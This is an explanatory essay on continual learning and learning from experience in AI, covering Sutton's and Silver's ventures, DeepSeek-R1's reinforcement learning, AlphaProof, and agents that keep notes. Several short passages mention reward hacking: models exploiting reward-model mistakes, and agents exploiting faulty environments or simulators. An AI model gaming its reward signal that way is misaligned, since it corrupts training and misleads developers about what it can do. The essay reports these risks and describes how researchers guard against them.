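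Javed and Sutton argue mainly from principle, while Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small computation running inside a much larger one, its environment, so the environment always has more capacity. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its eight neighbors. This simple rule is enough to simulate any computer program, including one that learns.

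Lewandowski and colleagues then score an agent by its "interactivity", which is high when the agent's future behavior is complex in itself but predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measured how much lower the agent's prediction error was than that of a copy that had stopped learning. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. That result depends heavily on the score, which rewards the ability to keep adapting. An agent with a different goal, such as sorting mail correctly, might still do well after it stopped learning.

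In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew, but deep nonlinear networks, the kind that language models use, struggled to sustain it. This fits the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, and a network that can no longer learn would gain little from a bigger world.

Continual learning has few realistic tests. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing simulated environments change in unnatural ways and don't really represent a small agent in a big world. They set out two criteria for better ones.

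Much of what people want from a model, such as arithmetic, grammar or the syntax of a programming language, also changes slowly. For the rest, people can put a description of the current situation in a frozen model's context. When Huang raised this in the interview, Javed agreed that some knowledge can stay in the context, but he said the weights should be updated too because basic skills sometimes have to change. Some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Few office tasks require relearning as deep as this, so the example supports updating the weights more strongly for robots than for assistants that write emails.

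### Is imitation a foundation or a dead end?

In September 2025, Sutton argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a poor base for later learning. He said they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and have no goal in the world against which to judge an answer right or wrong. Patel saw imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary, with pretraining giving an agent a reasonable starting point for learning by trial and error.

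Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that animals are a misleading model for a machine that learns everything from scratch. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth, so evolution must have supplied much of its ability. Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude replacement for evolution, and suggested that language models are a different kind of intelligence from animals, closer to ghosts distilled from human writing. He conceded that they depend on finite human data and so are an impure example of the lesson in Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which advises researchers to prefer methods that improve with more computation over building in human knowledge.

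Sutton has said that language models are both a positive and a negative example of that lesson. They showed how much a system could gain from computation by taking in the internet, but they are now limited because the internet is finite.

Alfred Lin, one of Sequoia's interviewers, raised schooling as an objection. He said that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, and that students learn the knowledge accumulated since then much faster than they could discover it themselves. Sutton replied that school is a small part of what people learn, and that even there nobody can show a student exactly which muscles to move. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the student has to find out by trial how to pronounce the word. The example supports his point about movement, but the student still learns the name of the capital from the teacher. Javed accepted that an agent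 should learn from human culture as part of its experience. Sutton agreed that prior knowledge and new learning need not conflict in principle, but said that in practice researchers attached to human knowledge had wanted to minimize learning.

Silver and Sutton's examples mostly started from human data. AlphaProof began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton also praise the Chinese company DeepSeek for a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but that model was first pretrained on human text. AlphaZero did start from random weights, in games where a perfect simulator could supply millions of rounds.

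More precisely, the disagreement is about whether starting from human data holds an agent back later. AlphaGo Zero's defeat of AlphaGo suggests that it might, but the two programs differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Human data clearly helps in open-ended tasks, where an untrained agent would almost never succeed by accident. An agent pressing random keys could go years without booking a flight, and so without receiving the reward it needs to learn. For these tasks, the evidence favors starting with imitation. It doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, and Patel and Karpathy didn't claim that it was.

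In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*). AlphaProof avoids this problem because a separate program checks its proofs, so Sutton's argument applies less to a model that learns from an outside check than to one working alone. In the Sequoia interview, he called language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" and put fluent use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. These fractions are his opinion, since no one can measure them.

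### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both men have since founded companies. Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, and announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The lab eventually aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

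Oak Lab also wants its agents to learn without storing or replaying data, as The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports. This would save memory and computation, and an agent could learn from its user's life without keeping a record of it. But replay is the most direct protection against forgetting, so the lab's algorithms will have to prevent forgetting some other way.

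The lab's first research post compares two ways of adjusting weights, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, spreads the blame for each error across all the parameters, so the network also learns from random noise. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD, which the lab has now extended to neural networks as NetworkIDBD, gives each weight its own step size α and adjusts it:

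log α ← log α + θ · δ · x · h

where δ is the current error, x is the input to that weight, h is a running record of its recent changes, and θ is a small constant. If the latest correction pushes the weight the same way as recent ones, α grows. If corrections keep reversing, which is what noise tends to cause, α shrinks. A weight attached to a useful signal therefore learns quickly, while one attached to noise hardly moves.

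In Oak Lab's tests, the new method found the real pattern in noisy data where SGD failed to. That supports a narrow claim about separating signal from noise, but it is far from showing that the method would work in a trillion-parameter agent. Javed said in the Sequoia interview that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, since just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. Sutton answered that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. This assumes that the old rate of improvement continues and that someone can build the 2,000-watt version now.

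Javed also said that developers couldn't apply these algorithms to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. He doesn't object to pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterward. He expects the new approach to perform worse at first than the best current systems, which will make it hard for outsiders to tell slow progress from failure.

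Kahn (2026) first reported, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. According to Fortune (2026), this was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. Adshead (2026) reported, in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

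Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that would acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining. This goes further than Javed, and further than the 2025 paper, which proposed building on existing systems. It would also be a much harder test of learning from experience, because the agent would lack the broad knowledge that a language model gets from text. These descriptions come from the company's founder and investors, so they are evidence of its plans, not of whether the method works.

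Other prominent researchers share some of these doubts about language models. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation, regards continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces. But many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to advance much further, according to The Decoder's article on Silver.

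## 2025 and 2026: language models trained by trial and error

When Silver and Sutton argued for learning from experience, developers were already applying a narrower version of it to language models. They took a pretrained model, gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, and trained it on its own successes and failures. Because the model had already learned from text, it could solve some of the problems from the start.

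### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with a model straight from pretraining. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it tried. Each training step for this first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic. It has to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer.
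2. A program scores every attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one and runs submitted code on test cases. Following the required format earns a reward too.
3. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards for all 16 attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
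4. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive A more likely and those of attempts with a negative A less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0 (leaving out the reward for format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. A group of 16 includes at least one success about 15% of the time if the model solves the problem once in 100 tries, but only 1.6% of the time if it solves it once in 1,000.

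Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the share to 86.7%.

The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. It suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. The researchers had not taught it to do this, though pretraining text contains plenty of examples of people catching their own mistakes. When the researchers doubled the length limit after 8,200 training steps, accuracy and length both jumped.

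DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages, using a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. For requests with no checkable answer, it added reward models, which are networks that estimate how helpful or safe an answer is. The researchers had kept reward models out of the training on reasoning because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. They used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

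### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics allows stricter checking than comparing final answers does. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems in Lean to get from about 100,000 human proofs to the 100 million of its own that Silver and Sutton mention. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of the language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A poorly translated statement may not match the original problem, but Lean still checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, so the reward remains correct.

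AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. With AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it solved four, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medalist level. AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### How much one attempt teaches

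AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both needed millions of attempts, partly because a pass-or-fail reward conveys so little. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. A success on a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts is more surprising and carries 6.6 bits, but it takes 100 attempts on average to get one. The table assumes attempts of 10,000 tokens.

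| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 |

A model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits of information per attempt, so making a fairly reliable model very reliable is slow.

Toby Ord of Oxford University compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model choosing among 100,000 tokens could learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Once it can predict most text well, a new token gives it only about 3 bits, or 3 million bits per million tokens. That is 30,000 times the best rate in the table. Ord thinks attempts at the hardest tasks might take a million tokens, which would put the ratio in the millions.

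Ord checked the figure of 3 bits by assuming that GPT-4 has roughly a trillion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, this allows 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weak evidence, because the number of bits used to store a parameter can differ greatly from the amount of information it holds from training.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. DeepSeek's results strongly support the second point. Its 5.3 million attempts could have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, the amount in about 1.8 million tokens of text at 3 bits each. It's hard to imagine that reading that much more ordinary text would have raised the model's AIME score fivefold. Whether a chain of reasoning led to the right answer is directly relevant to mathematics, while most of the information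 in a web page is in its exact wording.

Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models much better in the areas it covers but does little for them elsewhere. For example, DeepMind's early Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer unplanned abilities like those that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted.

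### Learning from what the environment returns

Scoring partial success can give a model more information from each attempt. A program graded on ten tests can receive 11 different scores, which could carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score.

An attempt at a computer task also contains information that isn't in its score. When an agent runs a command, the terminal returns text that the agent didn't write, such as a list of files or an error message. Developers normally let the model read this text but don't train it to predict it. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training models to predict it. They used 50,000 recorded attempts at terminal tasks by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, totaling 710 million tokens. About 45% of the tokens were terminal output,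 or roughly 6,400 per attempt. If each of these tokens held 3 bits of information, the output from one attempt would hold about 19,000 bits, compared with 1 bit for success or failure. The useful share is surely smaller, since some output, such as a random password or a timestamp, is hard to predict but teaches the model nothing.

The researchers trained some models to imitate only the recorded actions and others to predict the terminal output as well. They then gave all of them the same 135 steps of reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a test of command-line work with 89 tasks. The table gives the share of these tasks that the models solved in a single attempt and the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, before and after the reinforcement learning.

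| Model size and what it learned to predict | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, actions | 4.5% → 5.6% | 16.9% → 18.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, actions and output | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, actions | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, actions and output | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

Learning to predict the terminal's output made little difference before reinforcement learning and some difference after it. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.3 for 16, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained only on actions became worse at predicting the terminal's output than they were before this training. The models that also learned the output kept using a wider range of commands, which helps when they have many attempts.

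The effect carried over to a test of code editing in six programming languages, which neither stage of training had included. The 4-billion-parameter model that had learned the output improved from 1.0% to 13.9% in one attempt, and the one that had learned only actions improved from 1.4% to 9.7%. This is evidence against a strict version of Ord's claim about breadth, though editing code is similar to working in a terminal.

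Early Experience, a method from researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, trains agents without a reward. An agent tries actions other than the expert's, observes the results and learns from them, according to The Decoder's *Meta and Ohio State unveil Early Experience as a new training method*. The researchers present the method as a middle ground for tasks that have no clear reward.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

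A model can improve at a test by learning to solve new problems, or by solving more reliably the ones it could already solve occasionally. Giving it many attempts at each problem helps distinguish the two. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time scores 10% with one attempt, but 81% when it gets 16 attempts and needs only one success.

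In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues used this approach to compare pretrained models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model favor solutions it could already produce, and that it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

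This is plausible because GRPO can only strengthen attempts that the model has made. The 8-billion-parameter model that learned only actions also fits the pattern, because reinforcement learning raised its score with one attempt and slightly lowered it with 16, though the decline is within the margin of error. But the model that had also learned to predict the output improved on both measures, and it solved three tasks that no version had solved before reinforcement learning.

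Critics have objected to both the length of training and the test. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their model, trained for much longer on more varied tasks, stayed ahead of the original with many attempts and solved some problems the original never solved. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score of a model that gets hundreds of attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

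There is no sharp line between the two kinds of improvement. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts can hardly solve it in practice, so raising its rate to 80% gives the user something new. Practice on moderately hard problems can also help the model solve harder ones often enough to learn from them. AlphaGo Zero improved by such small steps. Its search kept finding better moves to learn from, whereas a language model stops improving when all its attempts at the remaining problems fail.

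### The cost of further gains

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare two ways of spending more compute. Letting a model write 100 times as much before it answers gave about the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He argues that the first reasoning models could improve rapidly because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, as it roughly did at first, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total cost. Another hundredfold increase would cost as much as 100 pretraining runs.

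*How well does RL scale?*, a web version of the essay, extends this to the jumps between generations of GPT, each of which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Jones, in his work on Hex, and Epoch AI both estimated that matching such a jump with longer thinking takes about 1,000 times as much compute when the model is used. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many factors of ten as longer thinking, so a similar jump would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

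This chain of estimates is fragile because it starts from a few results for a few OpenAI models and then uses an exchange rate taken from other systems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly calls the data on reinforcement learning thin. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, so long answers may not stay expensive.

More controlled experiments suggest that trial-and-error training has a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on training runs. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and many common adjustments to the method changed how quickly a run reached the plateau but barely changed its height. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, but its curve has no comparable plateau over the range that Hoffmann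 and colleagues tested. A better starting model or harder and more varied tasks might raise the ceiling, so the supply of tasks may matter as much as the supply of compute.

### Where the tasks come from

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs an environment, which combines a starting situation for each task, the tools the agent can use and a way to check the result. Mathematics questions with known answers make the cheapest environments. A software task needs a container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs that can run thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point.

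Laboratories, universities and startups increasingly use AI to build environments. In November 2026 Einsia AI (2026), a Singapore company, released 10,807 simulated tasks for robot arms that it had developed with several universities. Coding agents turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes and wrote a sample solution and a checker for each. Another agent rejected environments with faults, such as objects that passed through each other, because a robot could learn to exploit them. Training on about 17,000 attempts raised one model's success rate in simulation from 0.8% to 21.2%. The figures come from the company's press release.

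A language model can also simulate the environment an agent trains in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learned to predict what a terminal or other software would return, so that an agent could practice on the predictions instead of the real software. As with any simulator, the agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who debated Sutton, argued in June 2026 that training by trial and error needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he defines a grindable task as one that many agents can try in parallel from an identical starting point. His example is ordinary computer use, such as shopping online or filing taxes, where success is easy to check but models have improved much more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents can each fix the same bug in their own copy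 of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practiced the same checkout on its site. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but Patel describes the work as slow and labor-intensive. He also mentions other causes of the slower progress, including the shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies by itself. He sees no such solution for running a business, winning a court case or winning an election, where the result may take months or years and nobody can replay the events to find out which decision mattered. A lawyer might learn a useful lesson from one lost case, but a pass-or-fail signal gives a model at most 1 bit of information to spread over thousands of decisions. GRPO can't be used at all, because it needs several attempts at the same case to compare.

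Developers hope to get around this by training models on millions of checkable tasks, and Patel puts their spending on environments in the billions of dollars. He says they hope the tasks will teach a general skill at solving problems, which a model could then apply to a business or an election without having practiced on one. He doubts it, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. The gains in code editing after terminal training show that some skills transfer to related tasks, but they are far from showing that software tasks can teach politics. Patel would rather have models learn from their work after release, which needs no simulator.

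### Letting the agent choose what to try

Even with a large supply of tasks, someone has to decide what is worth practicing. In November 2026, Induction Labs claimed to have let a model make that choice. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model explored a terminal by itself and reached up to five times more varied states. The company used this experience to train a model of how terminals behave, without human-supervised data at that stage. It reports that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it had not trained on.

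The benchmark, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, belongs to a family that tests prediction. In the original AgentWorldBench, according to *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a model receives the record of a session and the latest action and has to predict what the environment will return. Beating GPT-5.6 Sol at this does not mean that the new model can complete more tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general model, probably with no special training in imitating a terminal. IBTimes UK attributes the results to the company, so the claim still needs an independent test.

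Academic work supports the general idea in simpler settings. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 rules for exploring without a task. The simplest form of curiosity, one of the rules, rewards an agent when the result of an action differs from what it predicted. The agents learned a model of their surroundings by exploring, and were then tested on specific tasks they had not practiced. In simulated movement, many of the rules did as well as training on the task itself. In the game Craftax, the best rule reached 51% of the performance of task training, and many of the others were no better than random exploration.

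Keller and colleagues found that self-chosen experience helped much less in Craftax, a world where progress depends on combining resources in the right order. Working in a terminal is more like playing Craftax in this respect than like controlling a walking robot. Curiosity based on surprise also has a well-known weakness, since a command that prints random numbers will surprise an agent forever. A fivefold increase in variety might therefore help much less than a fivefold increase in useful experience.

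### Better models or larger ones

So far, trial and error has mostly improved models without making them larger. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had as many parameters after training as before. Its 5.3 million bits of reward are equivalent to about 1.8 million tokens of text, which would justify adding only about 90,000 parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. This comparison is crude because reward is more useful per bit than text, but even a thousandfold correction would raise the figure to only 90 million.

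Other evidence even favors smaller models. DeepSeek trained several small models from other developers on the outputs of its large model, and they outperformed the original versions, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning can be transferred to a much smaller network. Long reasoning also increases the compute each parameter requires, because the whole network has to run for each of thousands of tokens. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor, while the company pushed ahead with reinforcement learning.

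The best argument on the other side is that a larger model starts out solving more problems and so has more successes to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter models beat the 4-billion-parameter ones at every stage. But two sizes and 135 training steps are too few to show how the best size changes with the amount of practice. An experiment like Hoffmann and colleagues' could show this by varying model size while holding the compute for reinforcement learning fixed. Researchers have run such experiments on game-playing agents and found that the best size grew with compute, but those agents started from random weights, without first learning from text.

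If trial and error eventually justifies larger models, it will more likely be because of the text that environments return than the rewards. Zhang and colleagues' recordings contain about 320 million tokens of terminal output, enough for 16 million parameters by the same rule, and developers can collect more by running more agents. But a fixed set of tasks returns much the same text each time, so the agents would need a steady supply of new situations whose outcomes the model can't already predict.

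## 2025 and 2026: learning kept in notes and long contexts

An agent whose model has frozen weights can keep what it learns by writing down lessons and rereading them before similar tasks. This method avoids catastrophic forgetting and needs no training equipment, so a company can use it with a model it only rents.

An agent can keep the full record of its past work in its context, the text the model reads before it responds. Or it can condense the record into short notes, save them in files or a database, and load only the relevant ones for each task.

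### One cycle, step by step

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the second version on a simulated bank. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes to the bank's database. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times, finishing a round of all 97 before repeating any. Its store of notes was empty at the start. One cycle went as follows:

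1. Before answering the customer, the agent searches its notes for similar situations. It searches again if the request changes.
2. It handles the request. The system discards any note the agent tries to save during the conversation, so that a confident mistake doesn't become a rule.
3. When the conversation ends, the agent learns whether the outcome was right. In one version of the experiment, it also receives the correct actions after a failure.
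4. The agent writes a rule in the form "when this situation arises, take this action", such as which card to open for a traveler who refuses an annual fee. If it failed and doesn't know the right answer, it may record only what to avoid.
5. The memory system files the rule under a question that a future agent might ask, and merges it with any existing note that makes the same point.

| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) | Solved again on the next attempt |
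|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, told only right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

The last column measures retention, the chance that an agent that has just solved a task will solve it again next time. Retention is fairly high even without notes, because those successes come mostly from a few easy tasks. Corrections helped Mistral Large solve many more tasks, but its retention was hardly better than without notes. With only a verdict, it learned less but retained more, probably because it was repeating solutions it had found itself.

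Models often failed tasks even when they had the correct answers stored. By the fourth round, Mistral Large had received the correct actions for every task it had failed, yet it solved only 23 of the 97, while Sonnet 5 solved 48.

In the first round, lessons from one task did little to help with others. By the end of that round the store held rules from nearly all the other tasks, but success was about the same as without notes (9 tasks against 6 for Mistral Large, and 26 against 22 for Sonnet 5). Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. They also argue that the agent wasn't simply looking up stored answers, because the customer behaves differently each time and the notes worked for another model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's finished notes, compared with 17.0% with its own, and Sonnet 5 rose to 31.4%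 with Mistral Large's notes. This shows that lessons can move between models, which would let a company keep them when it replaces its model. It doesn't show that they help with new kinds of work, because the notes covered the same 97 tasks.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

### When notes help and when they interfere

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. Its agents saw each of 300 tasks once. The tasks came from six benchmarks and included software repairs, web research, exam questions and customer service. Nobody told the agents whether they had succeeded, so they had to judge their own work before writing notes. The researchers tried five ways of keeping notes with three models, and repeated everything with the tasks in three orders.

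The gains were small. The average score rose by 1.37 percentage points over the same model without notes when each benchmark had its own notes. It rose by 0.75 points when the agent kept one set of notes and worked through the benchmarks one after another, and by 0.90 points when the researchers shuffled all the tasks together. One point is three tasks out of 300. Notes helped in 90 of the 135 comparisons.

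The results also varied by model. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.0 to 2.7 points with notes, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.9 to 1.75, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in all three arrangements. Yan and colleagues think that a model needs to solve enough tasks early on to have something worth writing down, and that a weaker model fills its notes with lessons from failures. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and one of the five methods raised GPT-5.4's score from 45.8% to 48.8%.

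Interference depended on how the notes reached the model. ACE, which puts its growing collection of strategies directly into the model's instructions, gained 2.28 points with separate notes for each benchmark but lost 1.26 when everything was shuffled together, presumably because advice about one kind of work hurt performance on another. A-Mem, which retrieves only the notes that match the current task, gained 1.93 points with separate notes and 2.22 with everything shuffled. An agent with a frozen model can therefore still show a mild form of the interference that McCloskey and Cohen found in networks, though here better retrieval can reduce it.

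The order of the tasks sometimes mattered more than the method. GPT-5.4 with A-Mem averaged 50% on the customer-service tasks when those tasks had their own notes, but the standard deviation across the three task orders was 36 points.

### Unfamiliar games

A model may improve on ordinary tasks by recalling something from pretraining. To rule this out, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with strange hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row and could carry over what they had learned. Scores for all the games share a scale on which 100 is the best known or estimated result.

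Li and colleagues compared agents that reread the complete record of earlier games with agents that distilled it into lessons, prompts or workflows. Across three models, the mean score was 44.5 with the complete record, 43.7 with the best distilling method and 33.0 with no memory between games. They emphasize that the raw record can beat distilled rules. It did so most clearly with Kimi K3, but two of the distilling methods scored higher with Claude Opus 5.

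They do give a good example of how distilling can go wrong. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of valuable gems and failed. Its revised instructions then prohibited combining gems of that value or higher, which ruled out a combination that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule was based on one attempt.

In half the games, the characters, menus or layouts changed each time while the rules stayed the same. Some agents improved much more slowly in these games. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per game when the same situation repeated and by 2.2 when it changed, while Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about feeding a king, one run of the small model GPT-5 Mini had recorded a choice that once worked but not why it worked, so it kept serving the dish listed first on the menu even though the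 menu was different each time.

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The best student in each game peaked at 84.3 on average, and the best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, peaked at 81.8. This comparison favors the humans, because the researchers picked the best student after seeing the scores but averaged each agent over three runs. The average student peaked at 43.6, below all but one of the agents tested. The average student also improved less between early and late games (10.4 points, compared with 21.3 for Opus 5 in OpenCode, another program for running agents). Unlike the students, the agents could write code, which gave them an advantage. On these games, current agents learn from a few hours of text at least as well as a typical student.

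### Thirty hours on an island

The clearest evidence that an agent can keep a skill in notes comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, only instructions that described them as curious. Every hour the researchers cleared the model's context and reset the island, but they kept the agent's files. One file was a log of events, and another held techniques and beliefs about the world.

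After 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks it had not been told about, with an hour for each, and compared it with 13 agents whose files were empty:

| Task | 30 hours of notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
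| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The weights were identical in both groups, so the notes must account for the difference. The researchers confirmed this by editing the notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard makes more. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change.

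False notes did harm in the same way. One agent had written that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built some of the shortest towers in its group and improved once the researchers deleted the claim. Six agents discovered that a block thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. One agent took 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point with its notes on this, but 19 minutes without them.

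These agents learned something general enough to use on a task they had never practiced. But the tasks took place on the same island, and the researchers edited the files of only three selected agents. The files also grew steadily, because the agents rarely deleted anything.

### Could a long enough context replace further training?

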